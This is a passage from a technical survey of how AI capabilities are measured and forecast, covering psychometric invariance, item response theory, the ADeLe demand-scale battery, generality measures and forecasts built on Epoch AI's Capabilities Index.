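Clipping stops one extreme score from dominating the index, but it can reverse a trend. Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 3 to 10 standard deviations above average while its vision score rises from −1 to 0. The index rises from 2 to 5 without clipping, but falls from 2 to 1.5 with a limit of 3. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile, about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above average.

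They also discuss whether to compare models with average adults or with experts. Their example does both, because AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics and the puzzle scores come from a more general group. Suppose average adults scored 0.5 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 12.7 standard deviations above average. With a limit of 3, its index would rise from 1.5 to 2.0, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.9 to 1.3.

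The right baseline depends on the purpose. Members of the public can use a comparison with average adults to judge when a model is likely to do better than they would. A comparison with experts is more useful to a company deciding whether a model could replace a specialist, or to a government worried about cyberattacks.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

CHC theory groups tests by how people's scores correlate, but AI models' scores may correlate differently. For example, Ilić and Gignac tried grouping tests by four human abilities, and the grouping didn't fit the scores of the AI models they studied.

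Individual models can also be very uneven within a single category of human ability. On two Wechsler tests of verbal comprehension, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored three standard deviations above the human average for general information but 1.3 below it for vocabulary. If those tests correlated at 0.7 across people, a gap that large would almost never occur in a person. Reporting only the average of the two scores as "verbal comprehension" hides the gap. The gap could also come from a fault in how the researchers adapted one of the tests.

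*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. The paper argues that a human test can be used to compare the abilities of people and models only if it has *measurement invariance*, which means that people and models with the same level of an ability have the same distribution of scores.

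With a constant αᵢ added, the one-factor model gives a score on test i of

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the ability, λᵢ is the loading, εᵢ is the remainder, and αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero. Full invariance requires all these terms to behave the same way for people and models. If only the loadings match, a rise in ability has the same effect on both groups' scores, but the scores may still not be comparable.

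Suppose a model and a person both have a reasoning ability of 1 and take two reasoning tests, one in words and one in pictures, each with a loading of 0.8. For people, αᵢ is 0 on both tests, but for the model it is −2 on the picture test because the model misreads images. Ignoring chance, the model scores 0.8 in words and 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 in pictures. An evaluator who assumes the human equation applies divides each score by 0.8 and concludes that the model's reasoning ability is 1 in words and −1.5 in pictures, although the difference comes entirely from vision.

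#### How often do evaluators check?

Most of the direct checks of invariance use personality or attitude questionnaires. *A Definition of AGI* and similar proposals standardise the testing procedure, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish invariance when the test-takers are machines.

Results from the questionnaires are discouraging. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models that took a standard personality test tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five factors found in people's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also reports that human factor models fit such answers poorly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025)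 gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

Findings from personality questionnaires are only indirect evidence about ability tests. A model can describe itself as outgoing without behaving that way, but it can't solve a hard equation just by agreeing with a statement. Ability tests have other weaknesses that need separate checks, such as images the model misreads and questions it saw in training.

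Such checks need a sample of models, but it is unclear what would make one representative when so many models are near-copies and new ones soon replace them. Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues note that the academic benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law could raise a model's overall score without making it more intelligent.

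### Why evaluators still use human categories

Human categories have an advantage because people will interpret the results in human terms anyway. Freiesleben argues that starting from a human theory keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning, though he expects that abilities may relate to each other differently in machines. Burnell and colleagues likewise call their list a starting point. They deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and accept that machines may have abilities with no human equivalent.

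The objection about invariance matters little for some uses. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates four uses of CHC theory, each of which needs its own evidence: choosing what to test, summarising how scores correlate, interpreting scores as abilities, and predicting performance or guiding decisions. An evaluator can use CHC theory as a reminder to test memory and vision as well as mathematics, even if models' abilities don't divide the way human abilities do. Similarly, a report that a model outscored 84% of people on a particular test can be true even if the test doesn't measure the same ability in models and people.

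Using that percentile to predict how the model will do on other tasks causes problems. A person who passes a law exam can probably also tell a real court case from an invented one, but a language model that passes may not be able to. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers who were sanctioned by courts for citing cases that AI had made up. A familiar label can make such wrong predictions more likely, because it brings to mind the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

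The needs of users and policymakers support comparing AI with people more than they support sorting its abilities into human cognitive categories. Someone choosing a model to write software wants to know how it compares with a programmer, and its "working memory" percentile may not help. Morris and colleagues suggest that users may find profiles of practical skills, such as writing or coding, easier to interpret, while policymakers may learn more from the tasks people give to AI. But such lists can be long, with about 14,000 skills in one European classification, and the value of a skill changes as AI changes the economy.

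A list of practical skills also doesn't explain why a model fails. To find out, evaluators can measure narrower abilities on scales that don't depend on a human population, then check whether the resulting profile predicts performance on new tasks.

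## Profiles measured by what tasks demand

A human-normed profile changes when evaluators compare a model with a different group of people, and a factor score changes when they analyse a different group of models. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by rating how much of each ability a task requires, then inferring a system's abilities from which tasks it can do.

### Why scores depend on who takes the test

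*Item response theory* is psychologists' standard method for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest version,

P(correct) = L(θ − b), where L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Other versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

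Only the difference between θ and b matters, so analysts have to choose where to put zero, and they often put it at the test-takers' average ability. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth with an ability of 4 is added. The average rises by one, so the original models' abilities become −2, −1 and 0, although the models haven't changed.

This shift does little harm, because the gaps between the models stay the same. A more serious problem is that different questions are hard for different populations of models. Suppose older models mostly fail picture questions and pass law questions, while newer models do the reverse. Adding the newer models makes the law questions look harder. A model tested only on the law questions then gets a higher ability estimate for the same answers.

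Factor scores also depend on which models are sampled, because the sample determines the averages and the loadings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of the first two factor analyses of language models, which found different numbers of factors. But those studies also used different tests, which may partly explain the difference.

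Item response theory also can't predict success on a new question until other test-takers have answered it. A variant from 1973, the linear logistic test model, avoids this by calculating a question's difficulty from its demands. However, it estimates only one ability for each test-taker, so it can't produce a profile.

### The ADeLe battery

A *demand scale* is a fixed rating of how much of one ability a task requires, whoever attempts it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 of them. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised common questions. A separate number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four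 options.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three example tasks for every level. On most knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. One question can have very different levels on different scales. For example, working out where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

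To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues tied them to the share of people who could answer a question correctly. A question's level is roughly the number of zeros in the group size needed for a 95% chance that at least one person gets it right. If a share p of people can answer, the chance that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so between 3% and 26% of people could answer a level 2 question, and between 0.3% and 3% could answer one at level 3.

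The scales therefore don't depend on which AI models take the test, but their levels still refer to a human population. These levels are a rule of thumb, because nobody has given the questions to that many people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to calibrate them by estimating how much of the world's population could answer each question. It uses results from people who took the tests, with a language model helping to adjust for who they were. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes this extrapolation as too fragile to rely on for now.

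OpenAI's GPT-4o used the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues call the rated collection *ADeLe*, short for annotated demand levels. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on it.

#### How reliable are the ratings?

Five of the researchers checked 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They then discussed large disagreements and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on the r_WG index and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

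The index is more lenient than it sounds, because it compares the disagreement with that of raters who choose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

Random ratings on six levels have a variance of 2.92, so an index of 0.86 implies a variance of about 0.41. Two raters would produce that variance if they agreed on only one question in five and were one level apart on the rest. That much agreement is enough to tell easy questions from hard ones, but single ratings aren't precise.

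Other research suggests that some demands are harder to rate than others. *KLEAR* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of 60 Korean questions with those of two people. Agreement on how much a question required the test-taker to apply knowledge was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings of the knowledge itself depended more on how each annotator was calibrated, especially at intermediate levels.

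A language model may also fail to keep the scales separate. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, language models' scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning correlated above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for human raters. Those models were fairly small, but if GPT-4o similarly gave every hard-looking question high levels on all the scales, the ratings would contain a general factor that came from the rater rather than the tasks. The human check can't rule this out, because people rated a separate sample of questions for each scale.

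### Reading abilities off a curve

To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is essentially the level at which the model succeeds half the time. At each level, they use only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this left 3,785 questions on knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

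As an example of using the results, suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 4 and a science knowledge of 2, every task needs both, and the chance of meeting each demand is L(2 × (ability − demand)). Multiplying the two chances gives the chance of success on a task.

| Task | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Chance of meeting each | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | 3 | 0 | 88% and 98% | 86% |
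| Naming a rare mineral | 1 | 3 | 99.8% and 12% | 12% |
| Chemistry problem | 4 | 2 | 50% and 50% | 25% |

The model will probably fail to name the mineral because it lacks knowledge. Raising its reasoning to 5 would leave its chance of naming the mineral at 12%, but would increase its chance on the chemistry problem to 44%. Its average over the three tasks, 41%, doesn't show why it is likely to fail a task or which improvement would help.

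Measured profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the harder one, which demands more reasoning. It scored 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA, which demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH but much more knowledge of science.

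The demand ratings also show what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure and to demand little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks did both. For example, scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended mainly on whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

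#### Strong models and uneven models

Very few questions are hard enough to test the strongest models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered 84% of the battery correctly, and newer models would probably leave fewer failures to analyse. The fitted curves also include an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20 and has half of the total weight. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

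The method can also make an uneven profile look flatter. Suppose the model in the example takes two sets of questions at reasoning level 4. One set needs no science knowledge, and the model answers 49% of it correctly, so its reasoning ability comes out at about 4. The other set also needs level 4 science knowledge, and the model answers only 1% correctly, so its reasoning looks much weaker. Both sets pass the filter because neither has a demand above 4.

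Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their article's supplement that the ability scores they report depend on how the demands are correlated in the test battery. A model's profile can therefore change when the questions change, although adding other models to the test doesn't affect it.

### Predicting success on new tasks

If the demand scales capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using the demand levels and the guessing number. They compared this approach with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was based on *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small Llama model with extra training for the purpose.

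Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions' accuracy as the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every question. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
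|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand levels were no better than the trained Llama's, although they took about four seconds of computing per model instead of 300 hours. They were better on new tasks and benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the alternatives.

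Predictions for reasoning models got worse on new benchmarks. The prediction score for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of very hard questions and the limited variety of the benchmarks.

These results support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictors learned from each model's answers to thousands of rated questions and didn't use its 18 abilities. The results also don't show that 18 separate abilities exist. According to a 2025 preprint of the article, the six most useful of the 19 numbers predicted success about as well as the full set, but the published version says that no subset came close in predictive or explanatory power.

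### One system's generality

A profile shows where a system is strong, but not whether it is reliable on everything up to some level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2021 that needs results from only one system. They plot its success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h, and define its *capability* as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate how far the successes extend into the harder tasks, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, and define the *spread* as

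S = √(2M − Ψ²)

*Generality* is 1/S. If a system solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, then Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. A rescaled version runs from −1 to 1. For difficulties from 0 to 10, three systems with the same capability can have very different generality:

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
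|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

This kind of generality is separate from a general factor. A hundred identical systems that each solved every task up to difficulty 5 would be fully general, but a factor analysis would find no factor because their scores wouldn't differ.

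Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a similar contrast in 496 people who solved 23 mazes. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but the average rescaled generality was 0.31, and some people were very general. The factor was weak partly because of noise, since each maze produced only a success or a failure. In a test of continuing letter sequences, two simple programs were highly capable but less general than most people, because they solved some difficult sequences but failed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

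The measure still needs a scale of difficulty. Researchers can calculate difficulty from the task itself, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember, or from how many other test-takers fail. The second method makes the measure depend on the population of test-takers again. The choice of scale can also change the result. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another.

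Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. Unlike the original, their formula for spread measures how far successes lie from their average difficulty, so a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 counts as less general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 5.

### Measurement layouts

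When a task needs several abilities, you can't tell from one failure which was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) compares results across tasks to find out. Its *measurement layout* is a diagram of how the features of a task and the abilities of a system combine to produce success or failure. A program then searches for the abilities that best explain the results.

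Suppose an agent in a virtual arena fails to reach a small, distant reward. It may navigate badly, see badly or both. Assume that these three possibilities and good ability in both are equally likely beforehand, and that an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the abilities it needs and 10% of the time without them. After the failure, the chance that it navigates well but sees badly is

0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 32%

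The agent then reaches a large reward at the same distance, which requires good navigation but not good vision. Multiplying each term by the chance of that success gives

0.81 / (0.09 + 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 75%

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 tasks that varied the size, distance and position of a reward. They estimated each agent's navigation and vision, any preference for turning left or right, and how erratic it was. Navigation and vision were correlated across agents, but some agents in the middle of the range were noticeably better at one than the other.

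A preference for turning left affects success on some tasks, even though it isn't an ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise argues for measuring AI systems' tendencies as well as their abilities.

Measurement layouts can handle combinations of demands that ADeLe's separate curves miss. But an expert has to decide which abilities matter and how they combine, and a wrong decision can produce a precise but misleading profile. Making these decisions is practical for a small virtual arena but much harder for thousands of varied questions.

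### When one ability replaces another

Burden and colleagues multiplied navigation by vision because an agent needs both. In other tasks, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Someone might recognise a friend by face or by voice, for example. If each method works half the time and they fail independently, the person has a 75% chance of recognising the friend, but would have only a 25% chance if both methods had to work.

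Demand levels alone don't show which rule applies. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a hypothetical question about the distance between two villages, with the information scattered across several documents. One model might find the details and do the geometry, while another might recall the answer. Rating the question as demanding in geometry would lead an evaluator to underestimate the second model's chance of success.

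This problem may be worse for AI models than for people, because models can have far more knowledge and use it instead of reasoning. Rating how unusual each question is helps with answers a model has memorised, but not with other shortcuts.

### Who chooses the scales?

Zhou and colleagues adapted their scales from an earlier list of 14 abilities based on research on people, animals and AI. They kept two scales separate if they could imagine many tasks that required a lot of one ability and little of the other, even if the two were strongly correlated in people or models. This avoids assuming a general factor, but researchers can still divide abilities more or less finely, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that any such list reflects the culture of its writers.

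Every scale also had to make sense to people. This makes the profiles easier to interpret but may exclude demands that matter only to machines. For example, extra white space in a prompt can change a model's answer but would hardly change the question's rating on any of the 18 scales. The current version covers only text, so it has no scale for vision or for using software tools.

Evaluators can look for missing demands by comparing questions with the same ratings. If a model consistently passes some and fails others, the difference must come from inaccurate ratings or from something the scales don't measure. Evaluators could then examine the failures, add a scale and test whether it improves predictions for new questions.

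## Forecasting from a single capability index

Forecasting a whole capability profile directly would require a long record of scores for every ability in it, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years to provide one. A simpler approach is to forecast a *capability index*, a single number for a model's overall level computed from many benchmarks, and work out the model's score on each task from that. The forecast then depends on how the index changes over time and how scores on each task change with the index.

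### The formula

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind it, which assumes that

score = L(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the score changes around the point where C equals D and the score is 50%. This is item response theory, with the same S-shaped function L, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

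| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. L(z) is 20% at z = −1.39 and 80% at z = 1.39, so the model needs to gain 2.77/α points.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has an index of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has an index of 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so any steady trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

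### Joining benchmarks from different periods

A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could still put all the models on one scale because some models had been scored on both older and newer benchmarks.

Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 36 points harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 50% on the new one, the recent model is 36 points more capable, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

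The result is sensitive to the linking models' scores. If the linking model had scored 95% on the old benchmark instead of 90%, the gap would be 43 points. In practice, many models link each pair of periods, which averages out some of these errors. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and repeated the calculation a hundred times, the estimated rate of progress stayed within about 20% of the original in 95% of cases. But the remaining benchmarks came from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

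### Extending the trend

Forecasts of the index usually follow the frontier, the models that had the highest index when they came out. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. This is about 13 points a year on the current scale, based on the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which was 0.84 units on the original scale.

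Epoch AI fitted two lines to data up to 1 September 2026. One was for reasoning models, which have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and the other was for earlier and non-reasoning models, which gained 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models gave a forecast of 168.0 for a record-setting model on 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. The forecast was about six points too low, equivalent to five months of progress at the forecast rate, and the result fell at the very top of the interval. Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. The frontier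 also moves in jumps. No model in the September data had beaten the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June, so the frontier fell behind the line over the summer before rising above it.

#### The missed acceleration

Forecasters made a larger error in 2024. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose that date as the worst case. The shortfall looks bigger on Epoch AI's later trend line for non-reasoning models, which reaches about 138 when extended to August 2025, while GPT-5 scored 150.

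Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by repeatedly fitting each one to earlier models and predicting later ones, mainly up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of four measures of progress, including the index. However, a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have fitted the line for reasoning models, because there were none yet. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the past data are consistent with a wide range of forecasts.

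#### From the index to a task

The formula converts a forecast of the index into a forecast of a benchmark score. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, an index of 168.0 gives an expected score of 57%, and the ends of the prediction interval give 49% and 71%. The real uncertainty is wider because models' scores also differ from what the formula predicts. In cross-validation, Ho and colleagues' formula had an average squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points.

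They also related the index to the *time horizon* used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. By extending both relationships, they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast converts the index to a time horizon far outside the range where anyone has checked the conversion, since GPT-5's index converts to only about three hours.

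### Filling in missing scores

A strong common factor is most useful for models that already exist. If a few scores locate a model on the main dimension, an evaluator can estimate its other scores without running every test.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. They stretched the scores with the inverse of the S-shaped curve, then described each model with two numbers, or factors, and each benchmark with two matching weights. To predict each missing score, they multiplied the model's factors by the benchmark's weights and added the results. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

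Their closest test to a real forecast used 27 newer models. For each model, they used only five of its scores and data from before its release to predict its other scores. The median error was 4.8 percentage points. Near the middle of its curve, a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 gains 2.5 percentage points for each index point, so this error corresponds to about two index points, or less than two months of progress.

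Half of the errors were larger than that, though, and the test could only use published scores, which are mostly for popular models and benchmarks. If developers tend not to report surprising results, the empty cells will be harder to predict than the hidden ones.

The predictions also depend heavily on the five scores from the new model. Those scores already reflect whatever was new in its training, so accurate predictions of its other scores don't show that anyone could have forecast its performance a year earlier.

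### Predicting a task from other tasks

A *scaling law* describes how performance improves as developers use more computing power, and finding one normally means training many models of different sizes. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this by using about 100 models that were already public. The method summarises each model's scores on standard benchmarks with a few principal components. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, and families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. An S-shaped curve then links the components to the new task:

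score on the new task = L(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

S₁ to S₃ are the model's values on the first three components, and the analyst estimates the weights and the constant c from models already tested on the task. With one component, the formula is equivalent to Epoch AI's, with w₁ as the slope and −c/w₁ as the difficulty.

Ruan reported that this approach could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests that didn't involve agents. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models also followed a smooth curve, which the approach could predict from smaller models.

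#### A test of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, checked how well such methods predict later models. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of later frontier models on six benchmarks. Some methods predicted the scores directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. Others first predicted an overall level, using either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

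| Overall level used | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The best method used the date to predict the first principal component, a measure of overall capability, and then used that component to predict the benchmark score. This cut the error by a third compared with using the date alone, as we would expect if one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. But few models were on the frontier in each period, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The six benchmarks were also all conventional tests of language models.

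Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks using Chatbot Arena ratings, which were available for almost every frontier model. One of the benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified, tests whether agents can fix real software. They predicted that in January 2026 agents would solve 54% of its problems with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best software around the model. The 33-point gap is about three and a half times the method's typical error in their backtest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed a similar gap, solving about 33% with their simple tools and 62% in the best public system. An index that gives each model one number can't predict both results unless the forecaster also specifies the software.

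### When the index stops predicting

The index predicts some of its own benchmarks much better than others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and its benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its index score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

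#### New training methods

The index rose faster after reasoning models arrived, and what it predicts may also have changed. Epoch AI also reported acceleration in METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning. Scores on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, kept rising at the same rate. The analysis could have missed a change because WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, but a forecaster who applied the faster trend to every task would probably have overestimated progress on WeirdML.

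A new method can also create an ability that older tests didn't measure. The benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data include questions about everyday common sense from 2019 and tests of operating a computer from 2024. Suppose every early model fails the computer test. The formula then gives that test a high difficulty, whether the test needs much more of the same ability or a different ability that no early model had, because the scores would be identical. The forecasts differ, however, because improvement in the index will eventually raise the score in the first case, while only training for the missing ability will raise it in the second.

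#### Tests that are too easy or too hard

The score rises by α × p(1 − p) for each index point, where p is the current score. With a slope α of 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at a score of 50% but only 0.2 at 98%. An error of one percentage point in the score therefore changes the estimated capability by 0.4 index points at 50% and by 5 at 98%. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, every model that answers perfectly will score about 95%, and its estimated capability will be 29 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is.

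Epoch AI's current method requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to give a model an index. It can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026) that the choice of replacement values affects the results. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 46 points above, so scores on other benchmarks have to offset an essentially arbitrary number.

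Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the formula probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. If so, a forecast based on that difficulty would predict that models succeed later than they actually will.

#### Tasks outside the battery

To predict a score, the formula needs the task's difficulty and slope, which can only be estimated from the results of models already tested on that task. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to run a small business, for example, has no fitted curve for that task. They have to assume that the job resembles some existing benchmark, and the index can't test that assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work.

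The mix of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the models' answers are the same. Adding more programming benchmarks could therefore gradually turn a general index into one that mostly measures programming.

### Why past fit doesn't guarantee future fit

The relationship between the index and a task is estimated from existing models, so it depends on how their developers divided their effort. In the earlier example, three developers split budgets of 2, 4 and 6 units equally between coding and vision, so the average of a model's two scores predicted each score perfectly. A fourth developer then has a budget of 8 and puts 6 units into coding and 2 into vision. If the abilities are separate, the model scores 6 on coding and 2 on vision. Its average is 4, as the trend implies, but the old relationship wrongly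 predicts a score of 4 on each task.

In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability determines every score, the new developer's coding budget would also have improved vision, and the prediction would have held. Past scores fit both possibilities. The index could therefore keep predicting well for years because developers keep improving everything together, then fail when they stop. Krakauer's evidence that the factor has already changed direction was weak, but past stability would not rule out a later change.

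Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that benchmark results also affect what developers decide to improve. If developers train specifically for the tests in an index, the index will rise faster than performance on other tasks. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks they hadn't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance. Reporting a benchmark result is only a rough sign that a developer trained for it, so the comparison could miss an effect confined to a few benchmarks.

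Forecasters can watch for a change by checking whether the newest models miss their predicted scores in the same direction on the same kind of task. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The indices therefore show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether models as a group are better at mathematics than at software engineering.

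## Forecasting when abilities advance at different speeds

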